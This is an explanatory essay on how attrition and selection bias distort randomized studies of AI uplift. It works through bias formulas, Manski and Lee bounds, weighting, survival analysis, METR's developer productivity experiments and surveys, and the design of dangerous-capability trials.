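Losing people or tasks before assignment changes whom and what the result describes, but the comparison stays fair. When people leave or don't finish tasks after assignment, the comparison can be biased, because having or lacking AI may be the reason for the loss. In *A Practical Guide to Dealing with Attrition in Political Science Experiments*, Lo, Renshon and Bassan-Nygate (2023) similarly distinguish loss before treatment, which threatens external validity, from loss after it, which threatens internal validity. The dividing point is when people find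 out which arm they are in, because someone who quits before then cannot be reacting to the assignment, even if a computer has already made it.

Researchers often ignore drop-out. Lo and colleagues checked 131 experimental articles published in one political science journal between 2014 and 2021, and 60% did not mention attrition. Of the 33 that reported losing people, only three clearly analysed the loss and adjusted for it.

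### The size and direction of the bias

The simplest way to handle missing outcomes is to ignore them:

naive estimate = average among remaining AI participants − average among remaining controls

Suppose a share m of one arm leaves. The average for the whole arm would have been (1 − m) times the stayers' average plus m times the leavers' average. The stayers' average therefore differs from the whole arm's by m × (stayers' average − leavers' average). Subtracting this error in the control arm from the error in the AI arm gives

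bias = m(AI) × gap(AI) − m(control) × gap(control)

where each gap is the stayers' average minus the average that the leavers would have had. In the earlier example of a tedious job, AI made no difference, but a quarter of the control arm gave up. The stayers averaged two hours and forty minutes and the leavers would have needed four hours, a gap of −80 minutes. The bias is 0 − 0.25 × (−80), so AI appears to add 20 minutes.

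Researchers don't know the leavers' outcomes, so they cannot calculate the bias and subtract it, but the formula still helps them judge how much a loss could matter. Losing 30% of an arm causes no bias if the leavers would have done as well as the stayers, and losing 5% of one arm moves the estimate by only one point even if the leavers would have scored 20 points lower.

Equal drop-out rates don't guarantee an unbiased estimate. Suppose AI has no effect on test scores, and each arm contains 50 beginners who score 40 and 50 experts who score 80. Twenty experts leave the AI arm because they find the assistant irritating, and 20 beginners leave the control arm because they find the test too hard without help. Both arms have lost 20% of their members, but the remaining AI participants average 55 and the remaining controls average 65, so AI appears to lower scores by 10 points.

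The direction of the error depends on who leaves and from which arm:

| Who leaves | From which arm | A possible reason | How AI looks in the naive estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker performers | Control | The work is too hard without help | Less useful than it is |
| Stronger performers | Control | They resent losing a tool they normally use | More useful than it is |
| Weaker performers | AI | They can't get the tool to work | More useful than it is |
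| Stronger performers | AI | The tool gets in their way | Less useful than it is |
| Equal numbers: weaker performers from control, stronger from AI | Both | Both kinds of frustration | Less useful than it is |
| Equal numbers of the same kinds of people | Both | Illness, holidays | About right, if AI would have helped the leavers as much as the stayers |

A safety evaluator and an employer should worry about different kinds of drop-out. If struggling novices leave the control arm of a laboratory study, the danger from AI looks smaller than it is. If staff who can't get an assistant to work drop out of a company's pilot, the assistant looks like a better purchase than it is.

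### Drop-out in online experiments

Psychologists have good evidence that what an experiment asks people to do affects who stays. Many psychologists recruit through MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, where a participant can quit by closing a browser tab. Zhou and Fishbach (2016) ran standard psychology experiments on such sites and lost 30% to 50% of participants. They showed that these losses could produce absurd findings in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*.

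In an experiment Collins describes in *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*, participants who wrote about eyeliner weighed about 23 pounds less on average than those who wrote about aftershave. Many people had quit when they saw the topic, and women made up 43% of those who remained in the eyeliner group, compared with 30% in the aftershave group. This imbalance is too small to explain all of the weight difference, although Collins attributes the difference to it. Women would have to weigh 177 pounds less than men for 13 percentage points more women to lower the average by 23 pounds. The people who stayed must have differed in other ways too, or chance contributed much of the gap.

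In another of the experiments, drop-out produced the plausible but false result that explaining their position on gun control made people more supportive of it. Zhou and Fishbach asked 198 people for their position, had half of them write an explanation of it, and then asked again. Of the people asked for an explanation, 36% quit, most of them opponents of gun control, while nobody in the other group quit. The researchers could detect this because they had recorded everyone's position at the start.

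The people who drop out may also be the most conscientious. In *Data Replicada #6*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, Joe and Leif (2020) repeated an experiment in which people wrote about three times when resources were scarce or, in the control group, three things they had done the previous week. Participants then judged the quality of computer monitors from their prices. As in the original experiment, those who had written about scarcity relied less on price.

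However, many more people had quit the scarcity task, which was harder to do honestly. People who wrote carelessly or wrote nonsense made up 23.4% of those who remained in the scarcity group and 11.1% of the control group. Their erratic answers about the monitors weakened the link between price and quality, and the original effect did not appear among careful writers. The original researchers replied that they had found no such imbalance in their own data.

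Drop-out could bias a trial of AI writing tools in the same way. If careful people give up on writing a long report unaided, while careless people finish theirs quickly, the control arm's reports will be worse on average than if everyone had finished, and AI will look more useful than it is.

Keeping more people in a study doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Joe and Leif tried again with 2,101 people, half of whom had to count vowels before being assigned to a writing task. The researchers hoped careless participants would either quit then or count so badly that they could be excluded. Total drop-out fell sharply, but many more people still left the scarcity group than the control group.

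Zhou and Fishbach reduced drop-out from about 50% to 20% by describing the task in advance, asking for personal information and explaining how quitting damages research. Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik (2023), in *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research*, tested similar instructions on Prolific, a site designed for researchers to recruit participants, and found no clear benefit in a half-hour study. Raising the advertised pay from $7.25 to $14.50 an hour made a larger difference, reducing drop-out from about 40% to 23%.

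### What attrition tests can detect

Researchers who lose participants usually test whether the loss is likely to have biased the result. *Testing Attrition Bias in Field Experiments* (Ghanem, Hirshleifer and Ortiz-Becerra, 2019) found that, among 77 economics field experiments with at least 1% attrition, 79% tested whether the arms had lost different shares of people, and 61% tested whether the people remaining in each arm had different characteristics. As the example of the beginners and experts shows, comparing the shares can miss a serious bias. It can also suggest a bias that doesn't exist, because unequal losses don't bias the estimate if the people who leave resemble those who stay.

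The better tests use an outcome that researchers measured before the experiment, such as each person's earlier score on a similar task. They divide everyone into four groups: stayers with AI, stayers without it, leavers with AI and leavers without it. Ghanem and colleagues then distinguish two questions:

- Is the comparison valid for the people who stayed? If so, the two groups of stayers should have had similar earlier scores, and so should the two groups of leavers.
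- Does the result also hold for everyone in the study? If so, all four groups should have had similar earlier scores.

Drop-out can leave an estimate valid for the people researchers trace but not for everyone in the study. This may have happened with Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid poor families if their children attended school. Before the programme, about 87% of the children researchers later traced were enrolled in school, compared with about 61% of those they could not trace. These rates were about the same in the treatment and control groups. The estimated gain in enrolment of 4.6 percentage points therefore looks valid for children like those traced, but may not hold for the rest. For adult employment, the earlier rates were between 46% and 49% in all four groups (traced and untraced, treatment and control), so there is no sign that the result is limited to the people traced.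 Because the two outcomes differed in this way within one experiment, the economists recommend testing each outcome separately.

In the example of the beginners and experts, earlier scores would reveal the problem because experts make up 30 of the 80 people remaining in the AI arm and 50 of the 80 in the control arm.

Finding no difference is weaker evidence, especially in a small study. In a pilot of an AI assistant for doctors, described in *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), only 16 of 29 participants completed the final form. Their earlier ratings did not differ significantly from those of the other participants, but with 15 people in one group and 13 in the other, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference.

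Researchers running larger studies can also read too much into a non-significant test for differences in drop-out. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), on conversations with voice-based AI, reports losing about 29% of 870 participants. Its test of whether the loss varied between conditions gave a P value of 0.064, and it concludes that drop-out was not systematically related to condition. If the true rates were equal, differences at least this large would arise only about 6% of the time, so the result is a reason for more checks.

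Scores from before the study also don't reflect what happens during it. Two novices may start with identical skills, and one quits because her cell cultures die in the second week. The groups would still match on everything measured beforehand, even though the person who left was heading for a worse result.

### Worst-case bounds

Researchers can calculate the lowest and highest effects that the missing outcomes allow, without guessing why people left. These limits are called worst-case bounds, or Manski bounds after the economist Charles Manski. They are easiest to calculate when the outcome is yes or no.

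Suppose 100 people in each arm start a practical test. In the AI arm, 90 remain and 63 of them pass. In the control arm, 75 remain and 45 of them pass. Comparing only the people who remain gives a naive estimate of 70% − 60%, or +10 percentage points.

The pass rate for the whole AI arm is 63% if the ten missing people would all have failed, and 73% if they would all have passed. The same reasoning gives a range of 45% to 70% for the control arm. The effect of AI therefore lies between 63 − 70 = −7 and 73 − 45 = +28 percentage points.

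In general, let p be the share of the whole arm known to have succeeded and m the share whose outcome is missing. Then

lowest effect = p(AI) − [p(control) + m(control)]

highest effect = [p(AI) + m(AI)] − p(control)

The width of the range, its highest value minus its lowest, is m(AI) + m(control), the sum of the two missing shares. Here it is 10 + 25 = 35 points. Recruiting more people doesn't narrow the range if the same proportions leave. A study that loses a fifth of each arm will have a range 40 points wide whether it has 100 participants or 100,000.

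Finding some of the missing people narrows the range. Lo and colleagues describe studies that contact a random sample of the people who dropped out and offer them more money to finish. Suppose the researchers choose ten of the 25 missing controls at random and eight of them take the test. Those eight can represent 80% of the missing group. The other 20% is still unknown, but that is 5% of the control arm instead of 25%, so the range narrows from 35 points to 15.

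Worst-case bounds work badly for outcomes such as completion time, because an unfinished task could have taken almost any length of time. Even with plausible limits, the range may be too wide to be useful. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, calculated such bounds for the effect of Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people, on hourly wages four years later. More than 40% of the participants had no job and therefore no wage to measure. The worst-case bounds ranged from wages falling by about half to wages more than doubling.

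### Lee bounds

Lee proposed a narrower range, which assumes that the treatment may make some people stay or make some people leave, but not both. In the example of the practical test, this means that some people stay only because they have AI, but nobody leaves because of it.

Under this assumption, the 75 people remaining in the control arm are all people who would stay in either arm. Random assignment means that the AI arm should also contain about 75 such people. The other 15 of its 90 remaining members are there only because they had AI, and people like them have already left the control arm. To make the arms comparable, researchers need to remove those 15, which as a share of the remaining AI arm is

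(0.90 − 0.75) ÷ 0.90 = 1/6

Analysts don't know which 15 people to remove, so they try the two extremes. Removing 15 of the 63 passes leaves 48 passes among 75 people, or 64%, which is an effect of +4 points over the control arm's 60%. Removing 15 of the 27 failures instead leaves 63 passes among 75 people, or 84%, which is an effect of +24 points. The true effect on people who would stay in either arm lies between these two estimates. When the outcome is a score, analysts trim the top sixth of scores for one estimate and the bottom sixth for the other.

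The assumption matters a great deal to the result. Lee describes a variant that does without it when enough people stay. Up to ten of the 75 remaining controls could be people who would have left if they had been given AI, and up to 25 of the 90 remaining AI participants could be people who would have left without it. Removing the best or worst results from both arms to allow for this gives a much wider range:

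| Method | Assumption about drop-out | Whom the result describes | Effect on pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive estimate | It did not make the arms different | People who stayed | +10 points |
| Worst-case bounds | None | Everyone assigned | −7 to +28 points |
| Lee bounds | AI never causes anyone to leave | People who would stay in either arm | +4 to +24 points |
| Trimming both arms | None | People who would stay in either arm | −11 to +43 points |

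Trimming both arms gives a wider range than the worst-case bounds because the trimmed range applies to a smaller group of people, and nobody knows who is in that group.

Lee bounds can be narrow even when many outcomes are missing, because the amount of trimming depends on the difference between the arms in the share missing. Ninety weeks into the Job Corps study, about 54% of wages were missing, but the two arms had nearly the same employment rate. The bounds put the programme's effect on wages between 4.2% and 4.3%.

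This precision is misleading if the assumption is wrong. In the example of the beginners and experts, both arms lost 20 people, so the method would trim nobody and give a single answer of −10 points when the true effect is zero. The assumption fails there because having AI made experts quit, while lacking it made beginners quit. Both reactions are plausible in a workplace trial of AI, since some people hate working without it and others hate being made to use it. The assumption is more believable when the AI arm has everything the control arm has and using the AI is optional.

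The bounds also don't account for chance. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports an online experiment in which 91 of 840 people dropped out after assignment. On one measure the estimated effect was 0.23, and the Lee bounds ran from 0.05 to 0.43, so drop-out alone couldn't have reversed the result. But the 95% confidence interval for the bounds, which does allow for chance, ran from −0.28 to 0.76. Trimming separately within groups of similar people can tighten the bounds. The researchers couldn't do this because 86 of the 91 had withdrawn, and Prolific hides the demographic details of people who withdraw. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking for those details themselves before assignment.

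### Exclusions that act like drop-out

Researchers can also cause attrition by discarding data. In the fractions experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, people practised with or without AI and then took a test unaided. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, because they wanted only participants who could do basic fractions. But the AI arm could get the answers from GPT-5 during practice. This rule and a simple attention check together removed six of 191 people from the AI arm and 43 of 163 from the control arm.

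The control arm lost many of its weakest members, while similarly weak people stayed in the AI arm and took the test without help. The AI arm solved 57% of the problems and the control arm 74%. The researchers acknowledge that the exclusions may have inflated this gap.

Lee's method shows that drop-out could account for all of the AI arm's lower score. The method trims 24% of the AI arm, or about 44 of its 185 remaining people. If those 44 solved none of the test problems, the other 141 solved about 75% of them, which is no worse than the control arm. The published average and spread of the scores suggest that roughly 44 people did solve none.

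In a second experiment, the researchers based the exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the AI was available. The arms lost similar shares of participants, 11.7% with AI and 12.9% without. The AI arm still scored lower on the final test, but by 6 points (71% against 77%) instead of 17. The second experiment also changed what the control arm saw on screen, so the exclusions may not explain all of the difference between the two results. Even so, the harm from practising with AI was probably real but much smaller than it appeared in the first experiment.

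### Weighting and filling in missing results

Bounds give a range, but many researchers want a single corrected estimate. One way to get it is to give extra weight to the people who stayed but resemble those who left. Each remaining person counts as

weight = 1 ÷ probability of staying

In the example of the tedious job, the control arm began with 50 fast workers, who needed two hours, and 50 slow workers, who needed four. Half of the slow workers left. If the researchers measured everyone's speed beforehand, they know that slow workers had a 50% chance of staying and can count each remaining one twice. The weighted average is then (50 × 2 + 25 × 2 × 4) ÷ 100 = 3 hours, the same as if nobody had left.

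Weighting works only if leavers and stayers with the same recorded characteristics would have had the same results on average. Suppose the slow workers who left had run into trouble and would have needed six hours, not four. The true average would then be 3.5 hours, but the weighted estimate would still be 3. More data from the people who stayed would not reveal the error. Weighting also fails if everyone of a certain kind leaves one arm, because nobody similar is left to represent them.

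Lo and colleagues suggest reporting worst-case bounds alongside a weighted estimate, because the bounds, unlike weighting, don't depend on having the right model of who leaves. In a trial of AI, researchers should estimate the probability of staying in the study separately for each arm. Beginners may be very likely to stay if they have AI and very likely to leave if they don't, and a single probability for all beginners would hide this.

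Analysts can also fill in the missing results. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which 32 people left while an AI system was arguing against their beliefs, three left an unrelated AI conversation, and none left the group given a list of information. The researchers assumed that those who left had not changed their minds. This is reasonable when the belief has already been measured, and it usually makes the estimated effect smaller. Uplift studies rarely have such an obvious value to fill in, because someone who abandons a new task has no earlier result on it.

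### Timed tasks that people don't finish

If a programmer abandons a job after three hours, researchers still know that the job would have taken that programmer more than three hours. Statisticians call such a time censored, and they can use it in survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live.

For each period, the method calculates the chance that a job still in progress will be finished. Suppose ten jobs begin together. Four are finished within an hour, leaving 60% unfinished, and people abandon two others at the end of that hour. Two of the four jobs still in progress are finished in the second hour, so the estimated share unfinished falls by half, to 60% × 0.5 = 30%.

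| Treatment of the two abandoned jobs | Unfinished after 1 hour | After 2 hours | After 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out entirely | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Survival analysis | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Assume they would never be finished | 60% | 40% | 20% |

Leaving out abandoned jobs makes the work look quicker than it was. Survival analysis improves on this by including the time people spent on those jobs before stopping. But it assumes that the abandoned jobs would have progressed like the ones people kept working on. That is reasonable if the study ended or a programmer fell ill, but much less so if people gave up because they were stuck, since those jobs would have taken longer than the rest.

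Baker, Fitzmaurice and colleagues explain in *Simple adjustments for randomized trials with nonrandomly missing or censored outcomes* that standard estimates are biased when an unrecorded characteristic affects both the outcome and the chance that the outcome is missing. Recording that characteristic and including it in the analysis reduces the bias. For programming tasks, difficulty is an obvious candidate, and researchers can ask programmers to estimate it before assignment.

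Researchers can also choose an outcome that is defined even for unfinished jobs. "Finished within four hours" is a yes or no outcome for every job that someone attempts, as long as the study allows four hours for each. Another option is the median time, by which half the jobs are finished. If people finish more than half the jobs in each arm, researchers can still find the median by assuming only that each abandoned job would have taken longer than that. Well over half of each arm finished in the Upwork experiment with GitHub Copilot, so a comparison of medians could have included the people whom the published averages left out.

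Failure to finish can itself be an important result. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of employees at the clothing retailer Gap to write a plan in half an hour. Everyone had Microsoft Copilot, but half of the pairs had to meet on a video call, talk the plan through, and have Copilot write a first draft from the transcript. Those pairs produced far fewer documents, partly because many couldn't connect to the call. The time of day may also have contributed, since all of them worked in the afternoon and all the other pairs worked in the morning. Farach and colleagues calculated Lee bounds for the quality of the documents, and also analysed whether each pair produced one at all. Comparing only the finished documents would have missed the procedure's most obvious drawback, which was that many pairs didn't produce one.

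## Why did METR's second developer experiment give an unreliable answer?

METR's first trial found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 19% slower in early 2025. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment to see whether newer tools had changed this. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they could not trust the result. The main reason was that more programmers were refusing to take part because they would have had to do some of their work without AI. The experiment lost people and tasks before and after random assignment.

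### The results

The experiment included 57 programmers with a median of ten years' experience. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories (collections of a software project's files). Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 were new and worked on a wider range of open-source projects, some of them smaller and younger. As in the first trial, METR randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI.

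| Group | Change in time when AI is allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, all 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative number means that tasks took less time with AI allowed. METR's "speedup of -18%" for returning programmers therefore means an 18% saving of time, not a slowdown. Someone who saves 18% of the time on each task can finish about 22% more tasks in the same hours. Both new intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to posts that presented the experiment as proof of an 18% productivity gain.

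The returning programmers saved more time than the other group, but the gap is only about as large as its standard error. Chance could easily have produced it, so it is weak evidence that their longer practice with AI helped.

The change from +19% to −18% is harder to attribute to chance, because it is about 2.3 times its standard error. But six of the original 16 programmers did not return, and the tasks had changed too. The reanalysis *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* estimates that a repeat of the first trial could plausibly find anything from 55% less time to 193% more, even with no progress in AI. This assumes that effects vary between repeats as much as they do in medical and economic trials. METR thinks, mostly from talking to participants, that AI was helping programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it regards the experiment as only very weak evidence of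 how much more.

### What the experiment lost

| Problem | When it arose | Probable effect on the estimated benefit of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers declined to join, or left | Before assignment of the missing tasks | Lowered it |
| Programmers withheld tasks | Before | Lowered it |
| Lower pay | Mostly before | Lowered it, by encouraging both of the problems above |
| Programmers didn't finish tasks without AI | After | Probably lowered it |
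| Programmers ran several AI agents at once | After | Unclear, but lowered it if they recorded waiting time |

METR found it harder to recruit programmers and to keep them. One participant in the first trial hesitated to return, explaining, "I really like using AI". When programmers leave between tasks, the study loses only tasks that METR has not yet assigned, so their departure counts as a loss before assignment.

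Between 30% and 50% of the programmers surveyed said they were withholding some tasks. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. An invented example shows how this affects the estimate. Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks that would each take equally long without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on 50 of them and 60% on the other 50, an average of 35%. If the programmer withholds 30 of the tasks on which AI saves 60%, the average among the remaining 70 is

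(50 × 10% + 20 × 60%) ÷ 70 ≈ 24%

This is the correct figure for the 70 tasks in the experiment, but not for all 100.

Withholding tasks can also hide progress from one year to the next. Suppose AI improves until it saves 80% on the second 50 tasks, so the programmer withholds 45 of them. The true average saving rises from 35% to 45%, but the experiment's estimate falls from 24% to about 16%. METR expects this kind of selection to get worse as models improve.

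METR paid programmers $150 an hour in the first trial but $50 in the second, which probably made them less willing to work without AI. METR thinks the selection was mainly caused by programmers' higher expectations of AI and that lower pay contributed, but it can't directly separate the two effects because the pay and the tools changed together. Lower pay may also have deterred programmers with well-paid alternatives, and it isn't clear whether they would have gained more or less from AI than those who took part.

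Some programmers were also less likely to finish a task when they were randomly assigned to do it without AI. One finished none of these unaided tasks, so that person's AI-assisted work could be compared only with other people's unaided work. This differential attrition makes AI look less useful than it was if programmers mostly abandoned the slowest of their unaided tasks. METR considered this a smaller problem than the refusals, but its report does not give the number of unfinished tasks.

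As coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex spread, programmers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and some found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With AI it still takes an hour, but the programmer spends only 15 minutes of that giving instructions and checking the result, and the other 45 on other work. Recording the full hour gives a time saving of zero, while recording only the programmer's 15 minutes gives a saving of 75%. Someone waiting for the finished task cares about the hour, but an employer paying for the programmer's time cares about the 15 minutes. This difficulty arises mainly when people can use AI, so it doesn't cancel out when the two conditions are compared.

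Some programmers also said that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, for instance in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. Comparing times understates AI's benefit if people use it to write better-tested code, and overstates it if they use it to write worse code.

### Is the estimate a lower bound?

METR concluded that its estimate was likely a lower bound on AI's true effect on these programmers. This is plausible, but it does not mean that AI saved at least 4% or 18% of their time. Chance may have raised the estimate by more than selection lowered it, and the confidence intervals are wide enough to allow for that.

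The argument also requires that programmers withheld the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. Refusing to work without AI shows that someone expects a benefit or dislikes unaided work, but it doesn't measure the benefit. In the first trial, programmers expected AI to speed them up, but it slowed them down. A programmer may also withhold a tedious task because AI makes it more bearable, even if not much faster. In the invented example, if the 30 withheld tasks had come from the half on which AI saves only 10%, the estimate would be about 46%, above the true 35%.

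People can misjudge how much AI helps on average and still know which tasks it helps with most. A programmer who expects AI to save 20% of the time on one task and 60% on another, when it actually saves 0% and 30%, is too optimistic about both but has ranked them correctly. METR's argument depends only on the ranking being right.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used the published data to look for such a pattern. Before each assignment, the programmers had forecast how long the task would take with AI and without it. TFD, a blogger, compared tasks with a forecast saving of at least an hour with the rest:

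| Tasks or people | Estimated time saved with AI |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 6% |
| Forecast saving of at least 60 minutes | 12% |
| Smaller forecast saving | 5% |
| Programmer with the largest estimated saving | 25% |

The larger saving on tasks that programmers expected AI to speed up only weakly supports METR's argument. TFD chose the 60-minute threshold after some experimentation, partly because it gave a larger difference, and did not estimate the uncertainty. Programmers can forecast a saving of an hour only on tasks they expect to take more than an hour without AI, so the comparison also partly separates long tasks from short ones.

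TFD then roughly adjusted for selection by assuming that half the tasks and half the programmers were missing. It added 7 percentage points, the difference between 12% and 5%, to the saving on the missing tasks, and assumed that the missing programmers benefit as much as the one with the largest saving. This gives a saving of about 10% for programmers like those observed and 29% for the missing ones, or roughly 20% overall. TFD chose assumptions that favour a large benefit, and warned that no calculation from these data can truly correct for tasks nobody observed. Programmers who refuse to work without AI may benefit more from it than any who agreed to do so.

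METR thinks selection affected a minority of programmers and tasks, which limits how much it could have lowered the estimate. Suppose a third of the work was missing and AI saved 6% on the rest. Even if AI had done all the missing work instantly, the average saving would have been (2 × 6% + 100%) ÷ 3, or about 37%. The saving could have reached 50%, which would mean working twice as fast, only if more than a third of the work was missing or the 6% was too low for other reasons, such as chance, unfinished tasks or the way people recorded their time.

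Some biases may have raised the estimate. People who dislike working without AI may put less effort into tasks they have to do without it, particularly if they are paid by the hour. They may also be out of practice. *cyborg evals* argues that engineers who now depend on AI are significantly slower without it than engineers were before such tools existed. It gives the example of a task that took eight hours in 2024 and now takes 20 without AI. If the task took eight hours with AI, an experiment today would find a 60% saving, although AI users would be no faster than engineers were in 2024.

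The choice of tasks creates another upward bias if the result is used to measure the value AI adds. Some programmers told METR that they now attempted different kinds of tasks, ones that suited AI agents. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* separates AI's effect on the tasks people did before, its effect on the tasks they do now, and its effect on the value of their work. When people take on tasks only because AI makes them quick, the time saved on those tasks overstates the gain in value.

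METR is probably right that its estimate is too low as a measure of the time AI saved on the programmers' own mix of tasks, because the most direct accounts from participants describe withholding the tasks they expected AI to speed up most. The case is weaker if the estimate is taken to measure how much AI increased the value of their work, or how much they have gained since before they used AI.

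### Other ways to measure the benefit

METR proposed several changes to its experiments. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay could persuade more programmers to accept working without AI. Giving every programmer the same task would stop them from withholding tasks, but they could still decline to join. Assigning each programmer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would also make them less selective about which tasks they submit, but more of them would refuse to take part and the estimates would be less precise.

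Its other proposals, which don't require anyone to give up AI, are to analyse records of ordinary work, ask people about their productivity, and test which tasks AI agents can complete alone. METR has since used all these methods. For example, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses capability tests of public models as evidence about the acceleration of AI research. Such tests avoid drop-out among human participants, but an agent's success on a test doesn't show how much time it saves a programmer who has to find suitable work for it and check the results.

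#### Asking workers

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and got much larger figures than in the experiment. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, or taking 67% less time. When asked about the value of their work, respondents gave median estimates of 1.4 to 2 times its value without AI. They estimated that this multiple had been 1.3 a year earlier and expected it to be 2.5 in March 2027.

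Changes in people's choice of tasks can explain part of the gap between speed and value. METR gives the example of someone who spends about a tenth of the week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If the rest of the work is no faster, the overall speed multiplier is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

The website may nevertheless add little to the value of the week's work.

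The survey also has a selection problem, which may bias its result in the opposite direction from the experiment's. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, although the rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. Heavy AI users may be more willing to answer questions about AI, but they are also the most likely to refuse an experiment that takes it away.

METR also had reasons to doubt the answers it received. Its own staff, who knew that participants in the first trial had overestimated AI's benefit, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents gave multipliers of ten or more on at least two of the questions about value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Earlier in May, in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had criticised the sample size and question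 framing of a company survey of AI model use.

The survey also asked how much of a month's salary people would give up to keep their AI tools for that month, and the median answer was 29%. METR treats this as weak evidence, since the payment was hypothetical and workers don't receive most of the value they create for an employer. It suggested that future surveys could make the choice real by removing some people's access for a month. That would show how strongly people want to keep AI, but they may want it partly because it makes work less tiring.

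#### Inferring uplift from company records

In July 2026 Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to infer uplift from the amount of code produced at Anthropic. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that a line of code was as useful as before and applied several economic models of how coding contributes to research. All of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

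The assumption about lines of code is doubtful. Demirer and colleagues found a similar increase in code among GitHub users who adopted supervised agents, but only 20% more releases. This shows that the amount of code may be a poor measure of finished work. It doesn't show that Kwa's estimate is too high, because research at an AI company differs from publishing software.

METR then examined Anthropic's records directly. A small team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing employee surveys and data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

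The main evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests of AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the range of results:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
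| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

This approach avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI, because nobody has to. But it has no control arm. METR compared the company's progress before and after a date, so it had to judge how much of the change was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Taken literally, these figures mean that for a doubling in pace, AI added 80% of the earlier pace and other causes added 20%.

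Outsiders cannot fully check that judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also measured how much faster the company's models improve, which can differ from how much AI helps a programmer. If agents do a lot of research on their own, the models can improve much faster than employees' productivity. If computing power is the main constraint, employees can become far more productive while the models improve only slightly faster.

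#### Comparing a new model with an older one

At the end of November 2026 METR returned to random assignment, this time giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants used either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer model Fable 5. They all had eight hours of active working time to make the same script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

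The design addresses several of the second experiment's weaknesses. Programmers cannot withhold tasks when everyone has the same one, and those who refuse to work without AI can still take part. Counting only active human time excludes the hours when an agent works alone. Drop-out could still differ between the groups, since people with the older model may be more likely to give up.

However, the result covers only one task and measures only the gain from replacing one model with another. To estimate the total benefit of Fable 5, researchers would need to multiply that gain by the gain from using Opus 4.6 instead of no AI on the same task. Measuring this second gain would again require people to work without AI.

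## How do time and drop-out affect studies of dangerous capabilities?

If a productivity study overstates how much AI helps, an employer might buy licences that are poor value, but it can cancel them later. Mistakes caused by a safety study that understates AI's help can be much harder to undo. An AI company might release a model with weak safeguards because novices gained little from it in eight weeks, while someone who means harm keeps practising for a year. If the company has published the model's weights (the files that let anyone run and modify it), it can't take them back.

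Overstating the danger has costs too, because safeguards also turn away biologists and security staff with legitimate questions. Let p be the probability that a model gives dangerous help, H the harm that safeguards would then prevent, and C the cost of the safeguards. The safeguards are worth having if

p × H > C

If H is 50 times C, they are worth having whenever p is above 2%. A trial that finds no statistically significant benefit rarely justifies that much confidence in a model's safety. The usual 5% threshold is meant to keep researchers from announcing effects that aren't real, which in this field is generally the less harmful mistake.

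Safety evaluators must also consider rare successes that an employer could ignore. Suppose nobody can complete a dangerous task without AI, but 2% of people can with it. In a trial with 77 people in the AI arm and 76 in the control arm, at least five people with AI would have to succeed for the result to be statistically significant, and the chance of that is only about 2%.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

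Those are the sizes of the two arms in the biology trial by Hong and colleagues. Active Site, the research organisation that ran the trial, describes it in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial of its kind. AI models were already doing very well on written tests. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The trial tested whether novices could turn the models' knowledge into practical results.

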